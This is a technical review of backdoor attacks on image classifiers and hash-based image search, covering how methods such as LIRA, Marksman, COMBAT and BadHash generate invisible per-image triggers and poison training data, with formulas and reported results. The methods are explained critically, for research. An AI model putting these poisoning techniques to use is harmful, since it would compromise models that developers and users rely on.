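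In the all-to-one setting, LIRA's attack success rate was 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10, the German traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, and clean accuracy was close to that of models without a backdoor. WaNet, which bends images slightly instead of adding noise, had already reached 98% to 99% on the same datasets, so there was little room for improvement. LIRA's low noise is more notable. The residuals were between a thousandth and a two-hundredth of the size of the input, and performance hardly changed when Doan and colleagues varied the noise limit over a hundredfold range.

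In the all-to-all setting, the attack succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on the first three datasets and 59% of the time on Tiny ImageNet. The Tiny ImageNet rate is lower because the model labelled only 58% of the clean pictures there correctly, and it cannot reliably move a picture to the next class if it misclassifies the original.

Two methods from 2020, one by Salem and colleagues and one by Nguyen and Tran, learned the trigger function and the poisoned classifier together. Doan and colleagues believed that their later method, LIRA, was the first to do this. LIRA added a strict limit on the trigger's visibility and a training procedure that works within it.

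LIRA's objective has neither a diversity loss nor a cross-trigger mode, so nothing in training stops one image's noise from activating the backdoor on another. Doan and colleagues emphasise that the noise varies from image to image, but their main experiments do not test whether one image's noise works on another. The noise could still contain a common component that the classifier has learned to detect.

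### Marksman and the choice of target

In all-to-one and all-to-all attacks, the attacker fixes the target for each image before training. Three of LIRA's creators removed this restriction a year later. Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, gave the generator a second input, the class c that the attacker wants:

T(c, x) = x + g(c, x)

Given a photograph of a cat, the attacker can generate noise that makes the model classify it as "ship", or different noise that makes the model classify it as "frog". During training, the generator receives images paired with incorrect target classes, and the classifier learns to output those classes. The objective again limits the change to any single pixel. Within that limit, it rewards a larger overall change, so that the trigger spreads across the image instead of shrinking to a few pixels.

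An attacker could also try to get this flexibility by planting a separate fixed trigger for every class. Doan and colleagues compared Marksman with three such attacks: one used a different patch for each class, one a different reflection, and one a different warp. They tested every image with every possible wrong label as the target. The table gives their results for the patches, the warps and Marksman. The poison rate is the share of poisoned images in the combined set of clean and poisoned images.

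| Dataset and poison rate | Patches: clean / attack | Warps: clean / attack | Marksman: clean / attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 93.3% / 48.7% | 89.4% / 30.8% | 94.3% / 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 88.2% / 99.0% | 92.0% / 99.9% | 94.1% / 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10% | 57.7% / 0.3% | 56.2% / 37.6% | 57.5% / 99.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 50% | 52.7% / 95.1% | 54.8% / 99.9% | 57.7% / 99.9% |

At the lower rate, the separate triggers mostly failed. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so each class's patch appeared in only a small part of the poisoned data, and the attack did no better than chance. At the higher rate the separate triggers worked, but clean accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points. Marksman succeeded almost every time at both rates, and clean accuracy fell by less than one point.

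Doan and colleagues describe Marksman as the first attack that can make the model assign an input to any class the attacker chooses. Their comparison omits the closest earlier method, a conditional generator from Salem and colleagues that already allowed this in 2020, with a success rate of about 100%. That generator's patches do not depend on the image, and they are plainly visible in the main experiments. Marksman's advance is to combine a free choice of target with faint noise computed from the image.

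### What control of training makes possible

In all these attacks except the early accuracy-lowering ones, the attacker normally trains the model and hands it over, as in BadNets, so the results are mainly evidence about the danger of accepting a trained model from someone else. Salem and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the loss can also add a term that penalises the model whenever a particular detector flags it.

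Two experiments suggest that a generator can still be useful when the attacker no longer controls training. Doan and colleagues trained a Marksman generator together with one classifier, froze it, and used it to poison the training data of a new classifier. On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, attack success on the new classifier was between 99.1% and 100%, even when the two classifiers had different designs. Salem and colleagues trained their generators on CIFAR-10, then used the resulting patches to poison MNIST. The attack reached 100% success with about 10% of the training set poisoned, while joint training had needed 30% to reach the same rate.

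Marksman's attack may succeed because its triggers can mislead even a network with no backdoor. Doan and colleagues suspect that their generator learns something close to adversarial perturbations, which can have this effect and often work on several networks. Their limit on pixel changes was ten times as large as LIRA's, which leaves more room for the effect. Applying the same noise to a classifier trained only on clean data would show how much of the success comes from the poisoning, but the main experiments do not include this test.

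Neither experiment tested whether a trigger made for one image still fails on another when the victim trains the model. A data supplier could imitate cross-trigger mode by including correctly labeled images that carry triggers made for other images, but could not adjust the generator as the victim's classifier learns. Both experiments also used dirty-label poisoning, so a person checking the dataset could notice the wrong labels.

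## How does it work when the attacker can only supply training images?

An attacker who only supplies images cannot adjust the triggers once the victim starts training, so the triggers must be easy for an ordinary network to learn without the attacker's help. Some attacks do this by hiding a signal that another network has already learned to decode, and others by tuning the triggers on a surrogate model.

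### Hiding a string in every image

Li and colleagues adapted their generator from StegaStamp, a system for hiding links in photographs. An encoder takes an image and a short string, such as the name or number of the target class, and returns a nearly identical image that contains the string. A decoder receives only the altered image and has to recover the string. The two networks train together on clean images, before any victim model exists. Their objective adds up four losses:

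- The residual loss grows with the size of the pixel differences between the original and the altered image, so it keeps the noise weak.
- The perceptual loss compares the two images as a trained vision network represents them. This comparison matches human judgement better than counting pixel differences, so it penalises changes that people would notice.
- The critic loss comes from a third network, which learns to tell altered images from untouched ones, like the discriminator in a GAN. The encoder lowers this loss by making images that the critic cannot pick out.
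- The string-recovery loss is the cross-entropy between the true string and the decoder's reading of it, so it is low when the decoder recovers the string correctly.

The first three losses would be lowest if the encoder changed nothing, but then the decoder couldn't recover the string. The encoder therefore has to hide the string while changing the image as little as possible, and the best place to hide it probably differs between a picture of a forest and a picture of a clear sky. That would explain why the noise varies from image to image even though no term in the objective requires it to.

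To poison a dataset, the attacker encodes the same string in some of the images and relabels them as the target class. The victim trains on the dataset as usual and never receives the string or the decoder. The victim model lowers its error by detecting whatever the encoded images have in common. The decoder can recover the string, which indicates that a neural network can detect this shared feature. To activate the backdoor, the attacker encodes the same string in a new image.

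Li and colleagues tested this on 100,000 training images from 200 ImageNet classes, and on about 30,000 training images of the 100 people with the most pictures in MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity faces. They poisoned 10% of each training set and trained a ResNet-18. The attack succeeded 99.5% of the time on ImageNet and 100% on the faces, about the same as with a fixed patch. Accuracy on clean images fell from 85.8% to 85.5% on ImageNet and from 97.3% to 96.5% on the faces. With VGG-16, an older design, the attack succeeded 98.6% of the time on ImageNet and 100% on the faces.

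A 10% poison rate is easy to spot in a dataset with this many classes. Each ImageNet class had 500 training images, so relabelling 10,000 images made the target class more than twenty times as large as any other. A user who counted the images in each class would notice without looking at any of them. Even at 2%, where the attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time, the target class would be about five times its normal size.

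The attacker does not need to train the encoder on the victim's data. Attack success was 99.4% when an encoder trained on faces was used to poison the ImageNet classifier, and 99.5% when one trained on ImageNet was used to poison the face classifier. The backdoors also worked on pictures unlike the training images, with attack success of at least 99.9% on photographs from another dataset, Microsoft COCO, and on images of random pixels. The random-pixel result is weak evidence without a figure for the same images before encoding, since a classifier might put most such images in one class anyway. The COCO result is more convincing and suggests that the models learned a signal common to all the encoder's outputs, which would also explain why triggers taken from other faces worked so well.

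The denoising-autoencoder attack was proposed in 2023. *IsBad* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, feeds an autoencoder with features found throughout each picture, such as the pattern of its edges. A denoising autoencoder normally learns to restore a clean image from a damaged one, but here it produces the trigger. Because the edges differ from picture to picture, so does the trigger. On ImageNet and MS-Celeb-1M, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time with a negligible effect on clean accuracy, and a generator from one dataset also worked on the other. The paper reports that a trigger made for one image does not work on another. If that holds for faces, it is the main improvement over the hidden-string attack, whose success rate was already close to 100%.

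### Keeping the labels correct

Unlike the hidden-string attack, a clean-label attack cannot relabel its poisoned images, so it has to make the network rely on the trigger in pictures the network could classify correctly without it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* that during training, the trigger appears only on pictures of the target class, where it should hide the features that normally identify that class. At test time, it appears on pictures of other classes, where it should instead make the network predict the target label.

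They trained a single generator to do both. It is a U-Net, an encoder-decoder network with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the input to the output. Its loss depends on the class of the picture. In their experiments, the target class was "gas pump". For a picture of a gas pump, the generator has to make a classifier output the label that had the lowest score for the original picture. For a picture from another class, such as a parachute, it has to make the classifier output "gas pump". A perceptual loss and a limit on the change to any pixel restrict the noise in both cases.

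The experiments used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at a poison rate of 5%. The attack succeeded 98.98% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 98.3% to 98.0%. The earlier clean-label attack by Turner and his co-authors succeeded only 15% of the time in the same test. That figure may understate how well the older method works, because the victim model was trained for just one pass through the poisoned data.

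Luo and colleagues also gave their attacker a large advantage by letting it train the generator against the same existing model that the victim retrains on the poisoned data. An attacker who only posts images online would not usually know which model the victim starts from.

Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *COMBAT*, replaced the victim's model with a surrogate. They describe a chicken-and-egg problem: the best generator depends on the victim model, but the victim model does not exist until the generator has poisoned its data. Their solution is to train the generator and the surrogate in alternation. In one step, the surrogate trains on ordinary images and on target-class images with the current trigger, all correctly labelled, as the victim's model later will. In the next step, the generator G changes to minimise

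L(f(G(x)), c) + λ₁ · (size of the noise) + λ₂ · L(h(G(x)), y).

Here f is the surrogate, h is a separate classifier trained only on clean data, c is the target label and y is the correct one. L is the classification loss, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the other two terms. If x is a picture of a dog and the target is "aeroplane", the surrogate should label the triggered picture "aeroplane" while the clean classifier still labels it "dog". The trigger therefore has to be something a network learns from the poisoned data, not a perturbation that misleads any classifier.

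At a poison rate of 5%, COMBAT succeeded 97.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, 99.8% on CelebA (another set of celebrity faces) and 83.8% on a ten-class ImageNet subset. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of normal on the first two and was higher than normal on the third. The best competing attack on CIFAR-10 was *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), a clean-label attack that uses one optimised trigger for all images. It reached 89.1% without its usual amplification of the trigger at test time. With only 25 poisoned images among 50,000 and a looser limit on the noise, COMBAT succeeded 72.3% of the time, compared with 47.9% for Narcissus and less than 10% for the other methods.

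The attack also worked on most victim models that differed from the surrogate. Across two other convolutional designs and three datasets, it succeeded 80.9% to 99.5% of the time. It succeeded only 23.1% of the time against a vision transformer, a different kind of network, trained on the ImageNet subset. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the subset's 13,000 images were too few to train a transformer. However, this transformer labelled 81.2% of clean images correctly, more than the transformer trained on CIFAR-10, against which the attack succeeded 87.1% of the time. The small dataset may have made the trigger hard to learn, but the transformer still learned the main task.

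COMBAT's generator computes its noise from each image, but the objective does not penalise a trigger that also works on other images. Huynh and colleagues treat an input-aware version as a separate variant, so the standard triggers may well be reusable on other images.

Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, found that such pixel triggers work less well when the training images come from an image generator. They studied datasets that mix real photographs with AI-generated variants of them. They attribute the lower success rate to generated images staying recognisable after the trigger is added, which gives the network less need to learn the trigger. On their ImageNet subset, a clean model's average confidence in the correct class was 0.33 for triggered photographs and 0.45 for triggered generated images. On a dataset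 of pets, the figures were 0.29 and 0.30, a difference too small to explain much. The theory behind the measure also gives only an upper bound on the attack's error, and a looser bound does not imply a larger error.

Xiang and colleagues instead put the trigger into the image generator's internal representation of a picture, before the generator turns it into pixels. This raised attack success by 46% on average. The internal change follows the same rule for every image, so the attack is a borderline case like WaNet.

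### Using a classifier's own gradients

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, do without a separate generator. They train an ordinary classifier on clean data and compute the trigger from its gradients, which show how the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter or darker. The method is a standard one for making adversarial perturbations:

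xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − α · sign(∇L(f(xₜ), c))).

The process starts from the original image, and each step moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that makes the chosen label c more likely. The operation Π then brings any pixel that has moved too far from its original value back within the allowed range. Choosing a different c gives a different trigger, so one classifier can produce triggers for every image and every label.

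Huang and colleagues call these triggers positive because they push a clean classifier towards the target label. A white square in a corner is neutral, since a clean classifier mostly ignores it. A negative trigger pushes the image away from the target, and poisoning with one failed almost completely. They argue that the victim model learns positive triggers more easily because these contain features that a network already associates with the label.

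They compared this with a fixed patch for each class, testing images with every wrong label as the target:

| Dataset | Classes | Wrong labels, 1% poisoned: patches / positive triggers | Correct labels, 10% poisoned: patches / positive triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 99.3% / 93.1% | 46.3% / 86.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.7% / 98.5% | 10.8% / 92.2% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 23.6% / 85.5% | 0.03% / 39.8% |
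| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 0.2% / 22.2% | 0.8% / 24.0% |

Patch triggers work about as well as positive triggers when there are ten classes and the labels are wrong. Positive triggers work clearly better when there are more classes or the labels must stay correct, although they still fail most of the time on Tiny ImageNet.

The same paper casts doubt on how well Marksman, the earlier attack with a free choice of target, would work for an attacker who only supplies data. Marksman's creators had reported at least 99.1% success when a frozen generator poisoned a new classifier's training data. When Huang and colleagues used a trained Marksman generator to poison 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set, success was only 37.5%. They explain that Marksman's original procedure poisons a new random share of the images in each batch. At a rate of 10%, an image has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of never being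 poisoned in 100 passes through the data. The classifier therefore learns from both the clean and poisoned versions of nearly every image, whereas a data supplier can provide only one version of each. The 37.5% result comes from a rival team's reproduction, but the procedures do differ in a way that favours an attacker who controls training.

### How much of the success comes from poisoning?

If a trigger already misleads a model trained on clean data, part of the attack's success has nothing to do with the backdoor. Three of the papers measured this by applying their triggers to clean models:

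| Attack and dataset | Success on a clean model | Success after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Two-phase triggers, Imagenette | 41.4% | 99.0% |
| COMBAT without the clean-classifier term, CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 94.7% |
| COMBAT with the term, CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 97.7% |
| Positive triggers, one target, CIFAR-10 | 74.8% | 99.9% |
| Marksman triggers, one target, CIFAR-10 | 0.6% | 32.8% |
| Fixed patch, one target, CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 99.9% |

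The two COMBAT rows show why Huynh and colleagues added the term with the clean classifier. The generator otherwise produced ordinary adversarial noise, and poisoning added only 3 percentage points to the success rate. With the term, nearly all the success came from the backdoor. Huang and colleagues deliberately keep the adversarial effect because it increases total success, so a victim who removed every poisoned image would still be open to much of their attack. The adversarial effect is weaker when the attacker's classifier has a different design from the victim's. In a test with several designs, the success rate on a clean model ranged from 40.9% to 75.5%, and poisoning raised it to between 81.6% and 96.8%.

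The Marksman paper suggests that its generator may learn something close to adversarial perturbations. The Marksman row is evidence against this, because the triggers had almost no effect on a clean model in this reproduction.

### What each attack assumes and how much it poisons

The hidden-string attack needs the least knowledge of the victim. The attacker needs only images to train the encoder, and these can come from another dataset. COMBAT and the positive-trigger attack also need labelled data for the victim's task to train a surrogate model. The surrogate's design doesn't have to match the victim model's, and a matching design did not always give the highest success. With positive triggers and correct labels on CIFAR-10, success ranged from 60.4% to 95.6% across sixteen pairings of four designs. The two-phase attack assumes the most, because its generator trains against the model the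 victim will retrain.

Clean-label poison rates understate how much of the target class is poisoned, because they are given as a share of the whole training set. COMBAT's 5% rate on CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images, all from a target class of 5,000, so half of that class carries the trigger. The two-phase attack also alters about half of the target class. By contrast, the positive-trigger attack spreads its poison over all classes. Its dirty-label rate of 1% on CIFAR-10 is 500 images, or about 50 for each target label, which leaves the class sizes nearly even.

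*Narcissus* gives its poison rate as less than 0.5% of the target class and 0.05% of the training set. Xiang and colleagues count only the target class, so for a dataset with ten equal classes, a 10% rate in their paper would be about 1% of the whole training set, as COMBAT measures it.

### Models taken from Android apps

Almost all of these results come from standard research datasets. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) tried the hidden-string approach on models that app developers had released. They collected 38,387 apps and found 89 models in 66 of them. Forty of the models classified images, and they could work out the task and labels of 11, including ones that recognise banknotes, traffic signs and pneumonia. They rebuilt these models in a trainable form, collected suitable images, poisoned some of the images and retrained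 the models.

Attack success with the input-specific trigger averaged 96.4% and ranged from 86.4% to 100%. A fixed patch averaged 95.3%, so the input-specific trigger was only slightly more successful, though it was harder to see. Average clean accuracy barely changed, falling from 91.2% to 91.1%. On four standard ImageNet networks, however, the same method lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 to 8.8 points, which a developer might notice.

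These experiments show that small networks of the kind used on phones can learn hidden-string triggers, and that some developers leave their model files unprotected. They do not show that anyone could poison such a model by supplying images, because the attacker in this study retrains the model and then has to get the altered file into the victim's copy of the app. Wei and colleagues ran their tests on a server and did not attack any app in use. The safeguards they recommend, such as encrypting the model file, would make it harder to copy and retrain a finished model, but would not help a developer whose training images were already poisoned.

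## How does BadHash make poisoned images with a conditional GAN?

Backdoors can also affect image search, where a user submits a picture, called the query, and receives the most similar pictures from a database. A system with a backdoor handles ordinary queries normally but returns pictures of the attacker's target class when a query carries the trigger. *Backdoor Attack on Hash-based Image Retrieval via Clean-label Data Poisoning* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a product search that returns the attacker's advertisements.

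*BadHash* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a conditional GAN to attack deep hashing systems. The generator computes an invisible trigger for each image, and the poisoned training images keep their correct labels. The attacker can only add images to the training set, and can at most guess which family of networks the victim uses.

### Hash codes and Hamming distance

A deep hashing model makes search fast by turning each picture into a short code of K values, each +1 or −1. The model's last layer has K outputs, and the sign function turns every positive output into +1 and every other output into −1. Training brings the codes of pictures with the same label closer together and pushes the codes of pictures with different labels apart. The sign function has no useful gradient, so training replaces it with tanh, a smooth curve between −1 and +1.

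The system compares two codes by their Hamming distance, the number of positions in which they differ:

d(c, c′) = (K − c · c′) / 2

The dot product c · c′ multiplies the codes position by position and adds up the results, so each match contributes +1 and each mismatch −1. Take a query and two database pictures with 8-bit codes:

- Query: + − + + − − + −
- Picture A: + − + − − − + −
- Picture B: − − − + + + + +

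Picture A differs from the query only in the fourth position, so the dot product is 7 − 1 = 6 and the distance is (8 − 6)/2 = 1. Picture B differs in five positions, so the dot product is 3 − 5 = −2 and the distance is (8 + 2)/2 = 5. The system lists A before B. Real systems use longer codes, usually 16 to 64 bits in these experiments.

### Measuring an attack on search

Attack success rate does not suit a system that returns a ranked list instead of a single label. *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced targeted mean average precision (t-MAP) for attacks that alter a query after training, but the measure works equally well for backdoors.

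Suppose a triggered query returns five pictures, and the first, third and fourth belong to the target class. The share of target-class pictures so far is 1/1 at the first picture, 2/3 at the third and 3/4 at the fourth, and these average 0.81. If the target-class pictures came third, fourth and fifth instead, the average would be only 0.48. The t-MAP is the mean of these averages over all queries. Ordinary mean average precision (MAP) uses the same calculation but counts pictures with the query's own label, so it serves as the equivalent of clean accuracy.

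A t-MAP is hard to interpret without a baseline, which is the t-MAP for queries that carry no trigger. Using 64-bit codes, Bai and colleagues found a baseline of 0.02 on ImageNet and 0.39 on NUS-WIDE, a collection of web photographs. A photograph in NUS-WIDE can have several labels, so an ordinary search often returns the target class by chance. A t-MAP of 0.4 would therefore be good evidence of an attack on ImageNet but almost no evidence of one on NUS-WIDE.

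### Why the query has to land in the target cluster

Hu and colleagues argue that a backdoor attack has to place triggered pictures more precisely for a search system than for a classifier. A triggered picture fools a classifier if it falls anywhere on the target's side of a decision boundary, so triggered pictures can form a cluster far from genuine pictures of the target class and still get its label. A search system returns whatever lies nearest to the query, so a triggered query has to land among the target pictures.

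Suppose the target class is "spider" and the codes of three classes centre on these values:

- Spiders: + + + + + + + +
- Birds: − − − − + + + +
- Lizards: + + − − − − + +

An attacker adds a trigger to a picture of a bird, and the picture's hash code becomes + + + − − − + +. The picture is now closer to the spiders (3 bits away) than to the birds (5 bits), but it is only 1 bit from the lizards, so the search returns lizards. A classifier could still label the same picture a spider, because training can move the boundary of the "spider" region to include it.

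Hu and colleagues support the argument with plots of backdoored models, comparing BadHash with the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues. Bird images with Turner's trigger stayed roughly where ordinary bird images were, while images with BadHash triggers mixed with the spider images. The plots cover only one pair of classes, and reducing 64 or fewer dimensions to two can distort distances.

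The obstacle is much smaller if the attacker can change the labels. Hash training pulls together all pictures with the same label, including any that an attacker has stamped and mislabelled. When Gao and colleagues put a BadNets patch on 5% of an ImageNet training set and relabelled those images, the t-MAP was 0.998. With correct labels and 0.6% of the data poisoned, it was only 0.013. Two other dirty-label attacks were less effective than the patch, with Nguyen and Tran's input-aware triggers reaching 0.211 and faint blended patterns 0.061.

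### Giving target pictures the features of another class

BadHash solves the clean-label problem by making target pictures resemble another class to a neural network. The attacker picks this other class, which Hu and colleagues call the confusing label. Suppose the target is "spider" and the confusing label is "boat". The generator alters a picture of a spider until the attacker's surrogate model gives it a code associated with boats, though a person still sees a spider. The attacker then adds the altered picture to the training set with its correct label, "spider".

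During training, the victim model has to place this picture among the other spiders, even though it contains strong features of another class. It can do so by learning that the generator's features indicate a spider. The training set also contains ordinary pictures of boats, so the model must learn to tell the generated features from those of a real boat. At test time, the attacker runs the generator on a picture of a bird, and the victim model places the resulting image among the spiders too.

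Turner et al. also made target images hard to recognise, but then added a separate patch as the trigger. BadHash uses the confusing noise itself as the trigger.

BadHash's design closely follows ProS-GAN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Prototype-supervised Adversarial Network for Targeted Attack of Deep Hashing*. Both have a network that turns a label into a code, a generator that alters an image to match the code, and a discriminator with one extra output for fakes. An attacker uses ProS-GAN only to alter queries to a search model the victim has already trained, while BadHash uses much the same components to poison the training data.

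### The label network

The label-based contrastive learning network (LabCLN) processes the confusing label. Its only input is this label, written as a list of numbers with one entry per class. For a single-label dataset, the list contains a 1 for the chosen class and a 0 for every other class.

Contrastive learning needs pairs of matching items, so Hu and colleagues make two versions of each label by label smoothing, which moves some of the weight from the chosen class to the rest. With M labels, their formula is

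l̂ = l(1 − ε) + ε/(M − 1).

For five classes and ε = 0.2, the chosen class gets 1 × 0.8 + 0.2/4 = 0.85, and each of the others gets 0 × 0.8 + 0.2/4 = 0.05. If "boat" is the third class, its label becomes (0.05, 0.05, 0.85, 0.05, 0.05). These entries add up to 1.05, although those of a smoothed label normally add up to 1. Sharing the 0.2 among only the four other classes would give 0.8 for "boat" and a total of 1. The error probably matters little, because with 100 classes the excess is only about 0.002. The experiments used two versions of each label, one with ε = 0.2 and one with ε = 0, which is the original label.

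LabCLN turns each version into a feature vector. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses, the first of which is the common contrastive loss:

L_s = −log [ exp(sim(f_a, f_b)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(f_a, f_k)/τ) ]

Here f_a and f_b are the feature vectors of two versions of one label, and the sum covers every vector in the batch except f_a. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones.

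Five labels give ten vectors, so each vector has one match and eight non-matches from the other labels. Suppose τ is 0.5, the similarity to the match is 0.9 and the similarity to each non-match is 0.1. The loss is then 0.96. If training lowers the similarity to each non-match to −0.25, the loss falls to 0.59.

LabCLN also produces a binary code by using the sign function to round its numerical outputs to +1 or −1. Rounding changes an output of 0.9 by only 0.1, but changes an output of 0.1 by 0.9. The quality loss measures this change over the whole code, so training moves the outputs close to +1 or −1. The classification loss measures how far the network's predicted label is from the label it received, which keeps the features specific to the class.

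After training, the attacker feeds in the confusing label and gets a feature vector r_b, which goes to the generator, and a binary code h_c, called the centroid code, which is the generator's target.

### Is the centroid code really at the centre of a class?

Hu and colleagues describe the centroid code as a well-designed hash centre for the confusing class. Earlier attacks computed such a centre from pictures of the class. Bai and colleagues took the codes of several pictures and used a majority vote to set each bit of the centre. For example, if the first bits of three boat pictures' codes are −, − and +, the centre's first bit is −. They proved that this centre minimises the total Hamming distance to those codes. ProS-GAN replaced the vote with a trained network, but its loss still compared the learned code with the codes of real pictures.

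The published losses for LabCLN use only labels, not the codes that the surrogate gives to pictures, so the centroid code for "boat" may not be close to the codes for pictures of boats. Either the paper leaves out a step, or the centroid code is just a distinctive target for the generator. The attack could work in either case, because it needs a strong, consistent signal that conflicts with a picture's natural features, and any distant code could supply one.

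Hu and colleagues also say that LabCLN learns which classes are similar and which are unrelated. ImageNet labels don't contain this information, because the list for "dog" differs as much from the list for "wolf" as from the list for "boat", and smoothing treats all the other classes alike. The contrastive loss can make the classes distinct, but it can't reveal that dogs resemble wolves. Labels in MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, are more informative because one picture can belong to several categories. The lists for "person and skis" and "person and surfboard" overlap, and a network could learn from that.

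### The generator and the discriminator

The generator G takes a picture x and the feature vector r_b and returns a complete poisoned picture. An ordinary conditional GAN starts from random numbers, but this one starts from a real photograph, and the side information describes the class whose features it should add. Training minimises

L_G = α₁·L_h + α₂·L_r + α₃·L_bd,

where the constants α set the importance of each part.

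L_h is the Hamming distance between the centroid code and the surrogate's code for the poisoned image. With 8-bit codes, if the code for a poisoned spider image differs from the centroid code in five positions, the loss is 5, and the generator has to change the image so that more bits match to reduce it.

The reconstruction loss, L_r, penalizes the generator for changing the image. It adds the overall size of the pixel differences to a perceptual loss like the one in Li and colleagues' hidden-string attack. Unlike LIRA, BadHash sets no fixed limit on the change to any pixel, so the generator can add stronger noise to an image if that lowers the other losses enough.

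The backdoor loss, L_bd, comes from the discriminator, which has one output for each class and one for "fake". With three classes in the order spider, bird, boat, the correct output for a real picture of a spider is (1, 0, 0, 0). The correct output for a spider that the generator has altered towards "boat" is (0, 0, 1, 1), meaning a fake boat. The generator is trained to make the discriminator output (0, 0, 1, 0) for that altered picture, meaning a real boat.

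Suppose the discriminator outputs (0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.8) for a poisoned spider image. Its loss, the distance from (0, 0, 1, 1), is 0.39, while the generator's loss, the distance from (0, 0, 1, 0), is 0.87. If the generator improves and the last output, "fake", drops to 0.2, the two losses swap. The networks compete only over this output. They have the same targets for the class outputs, so both losses fall when the discriminator detects features of a boat in the image. Training on the class outputs strengthens the trigger, and the competition over "fake" keeps it from looking artificial.

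Hu and colleagues stress that each poisoned picture has its own trigger, but every picture poisoned with the same confusing label receives the same feature vector, and training pushes them all towards the same centroid code. The varying noise may therefore still contain a common component, which would also explain how the victim model learns the trigger from so few examples. The objective does not penalise triggers that work on other pictures, and the paper does not test whether BadHash's triggers do. BadHash therefore meets the weak definition of a sample-specific trigger but has not been shown to meet Nguyen and Tran's strict one.

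### How the attack performed

Hu and colleagues used 100 classes from ImageNet and the 80 categories of MS-COCO. They trained victim networks with the hashing methods HashNet and CSQ. CSQ aims to cluster each class's codes especially tightly. In the main tests, the surrogate used one hashing method and the victim used the other, but both networks came from the same family, such as two ResNets of different depths. The poison rate was below 1%.

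The triggered queries came from outside the training categories. For a model trained on ImageNet, for example, the generator altered pictures from MS-COCO. Hu and colleagues call this a stricter test, and it does show that the generator can handle unfamiliar pictures. But it may also be easier in one way, because a picture from an unfamiliar category has no cluster of its own in the database that the trigger must pull it away from.

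The table shows the average t-MAP for each dataset and victim method. The paper's printed averages for CSQ on MS-COCO (0.531, 0.544 and 0.554) do not match its individual results, so the averages in that row are recalculated from those results.

| Dataset and victim method | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CSQ | 0.783 | 0.842 | 0.889 |
| ImageNet, HashNet | 0.851 | 0.848 | 0.862 |
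| MS-COCO, CSQ | 0.605 | 0.635 | 0.568 |
| MS-COCO, HashNet | 0.600 | 0.727 | 0.814 |

Poisoning had little effect on ordinary searches. With ResNet-50 and 64-bit hash codes on ImageNet, mean average precision (MAP) rose from 0.875 to 0.880 under CSQ and fell from 0.657 to 0.649 under HashNet.

The averages include some failures. The worst had a t-MAP of only 0.22 to 0.24, depending on the code length. It was on MS-COCO, with "computers" as the target, poison made on a ResNet-50, and a ResNet-34 victim using CSQ. "Computers" had the lowest score of the three MS-COCO targets in 11 of 12 comparisons, but each target was paired with a different victim network, so the network could also be the cause. On ImageNet, the ResNet-34 again had the lowest scores of the ResNets.

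BadHash's scores may vary a great deal between tests of the same pair of models. When the poison came from a HashNet ResNet-50 and the victim was a 64-bit CSQ ResNet-34, the t-MAP was 0.616 in the main tests, where the target was "roosters", and 0.901 in a separate test whose target is not named. Either the choice of target matters greatly or repeated runs differ, and we can't tell which without several runs per setting.

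In that separate test of transfer between families of networks, Hu and colleagues made poisoned images with a ResNet-50 or a VGG-11 and used them against a ResNet-34, a VGG-13 and a DenseNet-121. With 64-bit codes, the t-MAP was between 0.81 and 0.98 for CSQ victims and between 0.54 and 0.98 for HashNet victims. Images made with the VGG-11 usually transferred better. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's design can still succeed, though less reliably against HashNet.

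The MS-COCO results also lack a baseline, because the paper gives no t-MAP for a clean model. One of the targets was people, who appear in a large share of the pictures. Gao and colleagues measured clean models for their own attack, and these already scored 0.774 when the target was "person and skis", but only 0.028 when it was "giraffe". The problem is smaller on ImageNet because each picture has only one label. BadHash triggers are also designed to move a picture towards the confusing class, not the target, so a clean model would be unlikely to return the target class.

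### Comparison with attacks made for classifiers

Hu and colleagues applied three existing attacks to 64-bit search models:

| Attack | Labels | Poison rate | t-MAP, ImageNet | t-MAP, MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (white square) | Wrong | 5% | 0.517 | 0.432 |
| Turner and co-authors (noise and patch) | Correct | Under 1% | 0.613 | 0.383 |
| Li and colleagues (hidden string) | Wrong | 5% | 0.852 | 0.486 |
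| BadHash | Correct | Under 1% | 0.912 | 0.771 |

BadHash had the highest t-MAP on both datasets and changed the pixels least on average. The unequal poison rates favoured BadNets and the hidden-string attack, which also had the advantage of wrong labels. On ImageNet, however, BadHash had the lowest MAP of the four, at 0.846 compared with 0.875 to 0.885 for the others.

As with other clean-label attacks, the poisoned share of the target class is higher than the overall rate of under 1%. With 100 classes of equal size, an overall rate just below 1% could mean that nearly every image in the target class carries the trigger.

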